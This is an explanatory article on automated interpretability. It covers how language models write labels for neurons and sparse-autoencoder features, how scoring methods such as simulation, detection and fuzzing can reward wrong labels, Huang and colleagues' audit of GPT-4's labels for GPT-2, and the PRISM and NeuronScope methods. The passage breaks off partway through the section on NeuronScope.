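# When automatic labels for neural network features are wrong

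## How features are labelled automatically and how labels are scored

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in plain words what the internal parts of another model respond to. A model can have millions of these parts, too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model read a sample of the texts that activate each part and write a short label for it, such as "legal clauses" or "plural nouns". Public directories now hold tens of millions of these labels. Researchers use them to find which part of a model deals with a topic, to change how a model behaves, and to check a model for signs of something unwanted. Researchers also grade the labels, some of which are wrong.

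### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The last layer uses the list to predict the next token. Most layers contain a block of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and applies a simple function to it. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active when its activation is positive.

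Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated things. This makes them harder to label than a neuron that stands for one thing, which could be labelled fairly easily by finding what the texts that activate it have in common. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has use for many more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Each neuron is therefore part of many patterns and is active whenever one of them is.

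A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be the model's list of $d$ numbers for one token at one layer. An encoder turns it into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

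$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ come out of training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature. A zero means that the feature is inactive on this token, and a positive number measures how strongly it fires. Each feature also has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

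$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gao and colleagues' preferred variant drops the second term and simply keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, setting the rest to zero. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. More typical dictionaries hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is still too many to go through by hand.

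SAE training rewards good reconstruction from few active features. The loss doesn't measure whether those features match concepts that people would recognise, though they often seem to, and SAE features generally get better labels than neurons do. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a program has to label them.

### From activations to a label

The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI in May 2023, which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes, the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 on which each neuron was most active. GPT-4 received these texts with the activations written beside the tokens and wrote a short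 explanation as the neuron's label. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the label was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had labels scoring 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect prediction. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. OpenAI suggested that many neurons were highly polysemantic or stood for concepts that people have no words for. It also warned that even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit published later that year, found serious errors even among the top-scoring labels.

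SAEs provided better features to label, and the method's basic steps have changed little since. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes, step by step, a widely used implementation called Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI.

To label features automatically, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens, mostly web text, through the model and its SAE and stored where each feature fired and how strongly. Some features fire so rarely that even a sample this large provides little or no evidence for a label. In one SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, 15% of the features never fired on the sample and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

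The next step is to choose examples for the labeller, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues expect snippets this short to work poorly for features that depend on longer stretches of text, and they leave those features for later work.

The label depends a good deal on which 40 snippets the labeller receives. From the top-activating examples of one feature, the labeller produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. From snippets across the whole range of activations, it produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A scorer sorted texts correctly 93% of the time using the wider label, against 74% using the narrow one. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They produced a clear label about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample produced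 a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, with 54%, barely better than guessing. No sampling rule suits every feature, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the activation range.

The prompt puts the active tokens between markers and lists their activation strengths. The labeller is told to write a short description, may skip uninformative examples, and must not list several possible interpretations. These instructions are sensible if each feature has one meaning, but when a feature has two, the labeller has to cover both with one phrase or leave one out. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, which partly explains why so many labels exist and why people have read so few of them.

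Many automatic labels are published on Neuronpedia, a public website. It began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, built on OpenAI's data and code, and held more than 50 million labels by March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). A feature's page shows its label, the texts that activate it most and the next words it makes more likely, and visitors can test the feature on their own text. The site also scores labels, using a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). Neuronpedia has also tried a newer way to write labels, which feeds a feature's direction straight into a system that turns internal activity into text, without using any examples. This "sometimes" gave reasonable labels, though a proper comparison had yet to be done.

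### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The last step is to score the label. A second language model, the scorer, receives the label without the original examples and uses it to predict what the feature does. The three common scores differ in what the scorer predicts.

In simulation, the method Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts an activation for every token of a set of texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, over the tokens of all the texts together:

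$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The texts usually include both top-activating examples and random ones, because random texts alone would seldom activate the feature.

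Detection is simpler. The scorer reads whole texts and answers, for each, whether the feature fires somewhere in it. Fuzzing works on single tokens: some texts have the truly active tokens marked, others have the wrong tokens marked, and the scorer has to tell which markings fit the label. Both use balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\big)$$

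In Paulo and colleagues' main setting, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for random labels and 0.5 for guessing. They estimate that both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which is a large part of the tests' appeal.

The same label can get very different scores from different methods. One Gemma feature, labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature activates on "is" in certain sentences. The scorer could match the label to a marked "is", but could not use it to predict which sentences would activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a link but could not predict which part of it would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues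 therefore recommend using more than one score. A good score may also depend little on the label. Chen found that, on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, a rule that ignores the label can outscore the language model that reads it.

### The label as a classifier

Detection is based on the idea that a label can be graded like any other classifier, which EleutherAI set out in 2024 when it released the first version of the library. A label sorts texts into those that should activate the feature and those that should not. Its precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and its recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label.

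EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The example comes from a "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao came across during the OpenAI project. He was the first on the team to notice that labels tended to be too broad.

To illustrate the two measures, suppose that the word "stop" appears in 1,000 of a corpus's one million texts, once in each. It follows "don't" in 60 of them, "won't" in 40, and something else in the other 900. The feature fires on 100 texts.

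| Label (all counts invented) | Texts that fit the label | Of these, texts that activate the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The top label is too broad and the middle one too narrow. Suppose a flawless scorer runs a detection test on 50 of the activating texts and 20 random others. Only about one text in a thousand contains "stop", so usually none of the 20 will. With the broad label, the scorer then classifies every text correctly, and the label scores 1.0. The narrow label misses 40% of the activating texts and scores 0.8. If the 20 were instead close negatives, texts with "stop" in some other context, the broad label would match all of them and fall to 0.5, while the narrow one would stay at 0.8. Simulation scoring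 can also favour labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues report that the label "stop" scored high for OpenAI's "don't stop" case, and they expect this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

A feature's sensitivity to a pattern is the share of texts showing that pattern on which the feature fires, and its miss rate is the remaining share. For the pattern "the word 'stop'", the invented feature has a sensitivity of 10% and a miss rate of 90%. When the label names the pattern, sensitivity equals the label's precision, but calling the number precision suggests that a low value is the label's fault, while calling it sensitivity suggests that it is the feature's. In this example the label is at fault, because a better one exists. If a feature fires on most sentences about football and skips the rest for no visible reason, there may be no better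 label.

One way to estimate this share is to have a language model write new texts based on the label and count how many activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) presents such generation tests as a complement to the standard procedure. EleutherAI tried one with ten sentences per label and found that, for a significant fraction of labels, none of the sentences activated the feature. EleutherAI could not rule out that the model writing the sentences caused these failures.

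### Three ways for a label to be wrong

A bad label can have quite different causes, and it is worth keeping three of them apart.

Some units have no single meaning. Polysemantic neurons are the standard example, but SAE features can be polysemantic too, and some may follow no pattern that people can put into words. Any short label for such a unit will be wrong about part of what it does, however good the labeller is.

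Sometimes the unit may be coherent, but the evidence fits several labels. If all 40 snippets contained "don't stop", the three labels in the table would fit them equally well. A GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia may be a real example. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it as phrases related to the name "Random", and GPT-4o mini labelled it as the word "random" in the context of publishing or media. Snippets about the publisher Random House would fit either label. Choosing between them, or settling on the bare word "random", would require texts that fit some of these labels but not others.

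Sometimes the label fits the examples but not the concept it names. Suppose that a feature fires on the word "sorry" and the labeller calls it "expressions of remorse", which fits every snippet. But the feature doesn't fire on "I should never have done it", and it does fire on "the sorry state of the roads". This fault overlaps with the previous one, since "the word 'sorry'" was also available as a label. It differs in practice because more text from the same corpus may not expose the error. The word and the remorse occur together so often in ordinary writing that someone has to construct texts that separate them.

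How labels are made and scored matters most to people who choose features by their labels. Neuronpedia's search covers more than 50 million features and other directions, and ranks them by how close their label text is to the query. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents deceit, for example, can type in the word and get a list within seconds.

Even accurate labels leave such a search ambiguous. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that 82.1% of 722 features labelled by human experts shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers. Many of the 722 features concern grammatical number, so the overlap is probably smaller in other collections. McCann expects automatic labels to be shared at least as often but did not test this.

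Wrong labels can mislead an auditor who searches feature labels for deceit. If a "deceit" label has low recall, the feature also fires on things the label does not mention, and the auditor gets false alarms. Low precision is worse for safety work, because the feature does not fire on much of the deceit it supposedly tracks, and the auditor may take the lack of activity as a sign of honesty. A feature that does track deceit may also be labelled as something else, such as courtroom dialogue. The search would then rank it far down the list, and the auditor would have no reason to inspect it.

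## An audit of GPT-4's best-scoring labels for GPT-2 neurons

The first systematic audit of automatic labels came out in 2023, the same year as OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and four colleagues at Stanford University tested whether neurons behave as their labels predict, starting with the labels most likely to be right. They randomly chose 300 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. This score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a scorer predicts from its label. Bills and colleagues had reported "over 1,000" neurons with scores that high, and Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of the total.

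### Testing the labels on sentences

A label has to become something testable first. Huang and colleagues treat a label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings. The set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of naming the same years, so any experiment can use only a small part of it. The condition for a correct label is strict. For every string $q$ in the test data,

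$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S$$

where $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on $q$ and $S$ is the set of strings that fit the label. A label can break this condition in two ways. If a string fits the label and the neuron stays inactive, that is a Type I error, and it lowers precision. If the neuron activates on a string that doesn't fit, that is a Type II error, and it lowers recall.

To look for Type I errors, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the tokens fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes involved spelling, so they used a small program instead for labels about the form of words. They also removed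 sentences where the label was too vague to tell whether a word fit.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the strings that fit its label, and about half of the strings that activated it were outside the label. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired the same labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the labels carry information about their neurons. Precision was higher for labels about word form (0.78) than for the rest (0.62).

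Across the 300 neurons, the simulation score correlated with F1 at -0.1, so it did not help distinguish the better labels from the worse ones. All 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, and in such a narrow band the correlation could be close to zero even if the score separated good labels from bad ones over the whole range. Within this band, though, a label scoring 0.95 deserved no more trust than one scoring 0.82.

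One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence about grocery shopping. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues describe a neuron with the same label that also activates consistently on internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on". When it failed to activate on a day of the week, "on" was absent. A label such as "names after 'on'" might therefore fit better. If this is the same neuron, though, "on" can't be the whole rule, because the neuron also activated on "Wednesday" after "every".

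Another neuron, labelled "color-related words", activated in a sentence about a sky in shades of violet and pink but not on "magenta". The paper's appendix reproduces a prompt asking GPT-3.5 to check 20 words against this label. These words had apparently activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 accepted five of them: "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". The other 15 include "north", "narrow", "grandchildren" and "opened".

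A third label, "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was incomplete because the neuron also responded to the opposite. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, such as a pandemic having a "negligible" or "drastic" impact on the economy, and the neuron's activations had similar distributions on both sets. They inspected 100 labels with Type II errors by hand and found at least six of this kind, including the label "below" for a neuron that also activated on "above". More often, the extra activations were unrelated to the label and formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

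### How a half-wrong label can get a perfect score

Labels with so many errors had simulation scores above 0.8 because of the texts used for scoring. For each neuron, the scorer received five top-activating examples and five random texts from the corpus.

Huang and colleagues work through a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can expose the error. Let $p$ be the share of the corpus's texts that contain "2001". A random text lacks it with probability $1-p$, and five independent random texts all lack it with probability $(1-p)^5$. The chance that at least one of the five contains it is therefore

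$$1-(1-p)^5 = 5p - 10p^2 + \dots \approx 5p$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", then $p = 0.1\%$ and the chance that at least one of the random texts contains it is 0.499%, or about one in 200. In the other 199 cases, the scorer has no chance to make the false prediction. It predicts activation only on "2000", and the label can get a perfect score. On a test set with equal numbers of sentences about each year, the same label would have a precision of 0.5. It would take about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once.

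The calculation leaves out the five top-activating examples. A text that mentions 2000 is more likely than a random text to mention 2001 too, and if it does, the false prediction would lower the score. This omission matters less for words that rarely appear in the same text. In either case, the random half of the sample provides almost no protection against a label that is too broad.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this weakness more generally, on units from vision and language models. They took the set of inputs that matched a unit's correct label, doubled it by adding random wrong inputs, and checked whether the score fell. The correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of units when they sampled inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half of the sample consisted of top-activating inputs. They say this explains why Huang's team found low F1 scores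 for labels with high simulation scores.

They also point out that tests using generated texts have the opposite bias. These tests favour labels that are too narrow, because a language model asked for examples of a concept will write only some of the possible ones. Huang's audit is less exposed to this bias because only its precision sentences came from GPT-3.5's lists, while its recall sentences came from a corpus.

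### Information a neuron carries and information the model uses

A neuron could activate on every year in a text and still play no part when the model predicts which year comes next. Someone who read the neuron's value could tell whether a year was present, but the rest of the model might not use that value. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by changing the neuron needs to know whether it does. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their labels did not settle whether or how the model uses a neuron's value. They noted that a neuron that activates on periods could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

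Huang and colleagues explain their intervention test with the prompt "The year after Y is". They run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value, $z$. They then run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", and overwrite the neuron's value with $z$ while leaving everything else alone. If the neuron is where the model stores the year for this task, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. Written out, with $s$ for the source prompt, $b$ for the base prompt and $\tau$ for the behaviour of interest (here, the predicted year), the condition is

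$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

The left side is the model's behaviour on the base prompt after the swap, and the right side is its ordinary behaviour on the source prompt. If the model still outputs 2024, the neuron may encode the year, but the model does not rely on it here.

The year prompt is an illustration. For the experiments, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. The labels for these concepts cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total, a much wider set than the 300 best-scoring labels. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital or choosing "she" after "Alice". They tested each task on 256 pairs of base and source prompts and measured the share of pairs in which the swap produced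 the expected output.

Besides looking for single neurons that mattered, the researchers swapped groups of them. They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. One ranking used the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, another was random, and the third used how closely each neuron's activation followed the concept in the test prompts. The label ranking did about as well as the random one on every task except numbers, where it did better but still much worse than the activation ranking.

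The activation ranking had the advantage of drawing on the test prompts themselves. The labels seldom beat even the random ranking, which had no such advantage. Huang and colleagues conclude that choosing neurons at random would work about as well as using the labels to decide which parts of the model to edit.

The neurons did matter collectively. Swapping all of them had effects on every task, especially in the first layer. In that layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely could account for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the output.

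OpenAI had a causal check of its own, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaces a neuron's real activations with those predicted from the label and measures how far the model's output moves. With $D$ for the average distance between the altered and the original output, the score is

$$1-\frac{D(\text{predicted activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

where the denominator comes from fixing the neuron at its average value. Bills and colleagues found the check expensive and mostly used the simulation score, which they considered a reasonable stand-in. A high result would not have settled the question anyway. If a neuron hardly affects the output, both distances are tiny, and their ratio gives no indication of whether the neuron matters.

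### How well the defences hold up

OpenAI's labels are often vague. Over 30% contain "related to", and it is hard to know whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. The audit probably did not penalise labels for being vague, because the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences. If removing them biased the results at all, it probably did so in the labels' favour. The later experiments on SAE features are not relevant to this point.

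A better objection is that the audit's condition was too strict. OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 explained most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, while the audit counted any activation above zero. Raising the threshold might well improve recall, but it could not improve precision, because a neuron that doesn't rise above zero cannot reach a higher threshold. In a partial check of the threshold's effect, Huang and colleagues fitted a small linear predictor to each neuron's activation, which for a single neuron amounts to choosing a better threshold. F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

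The labeller was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and much stronger models now exist. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose with the labeller's ability, and rose again when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the activations. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on SAE features with GPT-5. It compared labels that GPT-5 wrote in one pass from top-activating examples with labels that GPT-5 had tested on new sentences and revised. The sample was small, with ten features from each of four layers in three models.

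A language model wrote sentences from each label to test it. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best of the original examples. Success rates for the one-pass labels ranged from 9% to 75% depending on the model and layer, and averaged about 30%. Rates for the revised labels ranged from 23% to 97% and averaged about 59%. These figures are not comparable with Huang's precision of 0.64, because the threshold here is much higher. They suggest that a stronger labeller still makes many errors when it sees only top examples, and that testing the label removes a good part of them.

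One of GPT-5's one-pass labels repeats the "2000 and 2001" mistake almost exactly. GPT-5 described a feature as responding to English contractions with "n't", but the feature activated on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". The old weakness in scoring also remains. In one layer, revising the labels raised the success rate from 12% to 23%, but the correlation between predicted and real activations stayed at 0.65.

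Redundancy might explain why swapping one neuron had no effect, because if many neurons do the same job, the others can make up for it. But it does not explain why groups of neurons chosen by label did no better than random groups, when groups of the same size chosen by activation did much better.

The evidence on redundancy in SAE features is mixed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest kind of feature, which responds to a single word and its variants. Deleting one such feature at a time significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. So a single feature can matter, even though a single neuron did not. In one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to near its old rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time, which Cho and colleagues take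 as a sign of redundancy. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most features had no causal effect in models of artificial languages with exact grammars.

Features, like neurons, can carry information that the model does not use. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, starts from the known problem that even features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects. Hoang removed the same feature in many contexts and found that few features shifted the output in one consistent direction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tried to predict which way the output would move when they removed a feature. Predictions from a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the activations, were right in only 17–35% of the cases where removal had any effect, which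 is worse than chance. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the feature, were right in 91–97%.

That leaves the possibility that single neurons were the wrong thing to label, which Huang and colleagues suspected themselves. They tried reading several neurons with similar labels together, again with a fitted linear predictor:

| Neurons read together | F1, neurons with the most similar labels | F1, random neurons |
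|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Groups of neurons predict the concept better than single neurons do, which supports the suspicion. But with 16 neurons, choosing them by label is hardly better than choosing them at random, so most of the gain comes from using more neurons.

SAE features look like better units than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first appeared in 2024) compared 100 random features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. A language model wrote labels for both and predicted activations from the labels, and the features scored as significantly more interpretable on average. Oikarinen and colleagues list this score among those that mix top-activating and random texts, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's score. The features also did better in a separate rating of how specifically each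 unit responded and in a manual inspection of 50 features and 50 neurons.

SAE features may be better units than neurons, but they are not necessarily the right ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones lack, and that a large SAE's features often break down into combinations of a smaller one's. Labels for SAE features can also have the kind of error that Huang's team found. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia labeled a feature as third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that label failed to activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

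## Features that respond to several things but receive one label

When neurons in Huang's audit activated on words outside their labels, the extra words often shared a theme of their own. A labeller that must fit two unrelated themes into one short label can name the more prominent one, choose a phrase broad enough to include both, or list words from the snippets.

### How a second meaning gets lost

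An invented example shows how much the choice of snippets matters. Suppose a neuron activates on 1,000 texts, of which 600 contain chess moves and 400 contain knitting instructions. Chess activates the neuron more strongly, so 95 of the 100 top-activating texts are about chess and only 5 are about knitting, even though knitting makes up 40% of all the texts that activate it.

A labeller that receives 40 of those 100 texts will get about two on knitting. It may well ignore them, since the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use lets it skip uninformative examples. If it receives only five texts, there is a 77% chance that none is about knitting. If the 40 texts came from the whole range of activations instead, roughly 16 would be about knitting.

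| Label (all counts invented) | Share of the top 100 texts covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chess moves" | 95% | 60% | 100% |
| "Abbreviated instructions" | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| "Nf3, e4, Qxd5, k2tog" | 40% | 25% | 100% |
| "Chess moves or knitting instructions" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring may not reveal the loss. With a flawless scorer, "chess moves" gets a detection score of 0.98 if the activating test texts come from the top 100, and 0.80 if they come from all 1,000. The vague label scores even higher, almost 1, unless the test includes close negatives such as recipes. The broad label "stop" in the earlier example had the same problem.

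Real labels can be just as vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier method's label for a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on "is", "be" and "it". The label describes these words as occurring in "declarative or imperative statements, explanations, descriptions, instructions", which covers most English prose.

### PRISM: one label for each group of texts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each unit five labels instead of one. To get a wider sample, the researchers run 512-token web texts through the model, average the unit's activation over each text, and take 1,000 texts at equal steps from the 99th percentile to the maximum. This range still covers only the top 1% of texts, so for a neuron that is active on most texts, it leaves out nearly all the texts that activate it. When the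 researchers widened the range to the top quarter, the labels scored the same.

Next, a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The k-means clustering algorithm sorts the texts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 most strongly activating texts in each group, with the active tokens in brackets, and writes a label for the group.

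To measure how polysemantic a unit is, PRISM compares its five labels with each other. The encoder turns the labels into lists of numbers $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_5$, and the polysemanticity score is the average similarity over the ten possible pairs:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\tau_i\cdot\tau_j}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert\,\lVert\tau_j\rVert}$$

Despite the name, a low score means the unit is polysemantic. If all five labels have much the same meaning, the score is high and the unit counts as monosemantic.

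The description score measures whether a label is right. Gemini writes ten texts from the label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these texts, $A_1$, with its activation on 1,000 random texts, $A_0$:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0||A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a text written from the label activates the unit more strongly than a random text does. A useless label for a unit that is always somewhat active should score about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues also report the difference in average activation between the two kinds of text, but this difference varies so much from unit to unit that it adds little.

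They tested about 60 units from each of four sources: neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. They compared PRISM with OpenAI's original labels for GPT-2 XL and with Output-Centric for the other three. Output-Centric considers both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes in the output (*Circuit Insights*, 2025).

| Units | Existing labels | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
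|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's headline score for GPT-2 XL is 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's labels. But that score uses the best of five PRISM labels for each neuron, while OpenAI's method produces only one. PRISM's average label scored 0.65, hardly better than OpenAI's.

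Two of the paper's checks help to separate the effect of splitting from that of having more attempts. In the first, PRISM scored 0.75 with one group, and so one label. Splitting into five groups raised the best score by 0.10 but lowered the average by the same amount. In the second, the researchers gave each neuron five labels taken from other neurons. These labels averaged 0.52, and the best of the five averaged 0.65. Choosing the best of five therefore added 0.13 even when the labels had nothing to do with the neuron. That is more than the 0.10 gained by splitting, so having more attempts could account for the whole benefit.

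PRISM's lead also depends on which model writes the test texts. In the main result, Gemini wrote both PRISM's labels and the texts used to score them, and the best PRISM label scored 0.21 higher than OpenAI's. PRISM still led when other models wrote the texts, but by much less. The gap was 0.11 with DeepSeek R1 and 0.05 with Phi-4. With Qwen3 32B, the best PRISM label scored 0.58 and OpenAI's scored 0.54.

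Another weakness of the best-label score is that it doesn't measure recall. For the invented neuron, a good "chess moves" label would earn a high score even if none of the other four labels mentioned knitting.

The evidence is stronger when several different labels for one unit all score well. The paper's main example is a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns. All three scored 0.98 or 0.99, which a lucky choice among five labels can't explain. However, the test texts can run to several hundred words. A text that long about someone's experiences will contain "a" and "an" many times, and probably some numbers, so a single pattern could produce all three scores.

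A group may also have more than one meaning. Gemini was prompted not to list the highlighted words, but one label begins "Apologies, add-ins, testaments, descendants, grades" and continues in the same way. Another is "Infants, food, and crafting". Labels like these suggest that the group was as mixed as the unit itself, or that the encoder sorted the texts by overall topic while the unit responded to something else in them.

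The results for SAE features are poor, perhaps partly because of the method. Many features activate on far fewer than 1% of texts, so most of PRISM's 1,000 texts would not activate them. The AUC formula also gives no credit for ties, so a comparison counts as a failure when the feature activates on neither text. I would not conclude from this table that SAE features are harder to label than neurons, although Kopf and colleagues lean toward that conclusion.

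Seven people also labeled the groups for eight units and rated how similar each unit's five labels were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's. One GPT-2 XL neuron got 0.40 from people and 0.38 from PRISM, while two Gemma features that PRISM rated as monosemantic got 0.90 and 0.80 from people. The participants saw texts that PRISM had already sorted, so their agreement supports the way PRISM compares labels but doesn't show whether the groups correspond to separate meanings.

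Running time also limits the method. Labelling took about nine minutes per unit on one GPU. At that rate, labelling an SAE with 16,384 features would take over 100 days.

### NeuronScope: splitting descriptions and refining them

NeuronScope groups descriptions instead of texts. GPT-4o first writes several long descriptions of what activates a neuron, including every plausible cue, and then splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and the most central condition in each group becomes a draft label. Unlike PRISM, NeuronScope does not fix the number of groups in advance.

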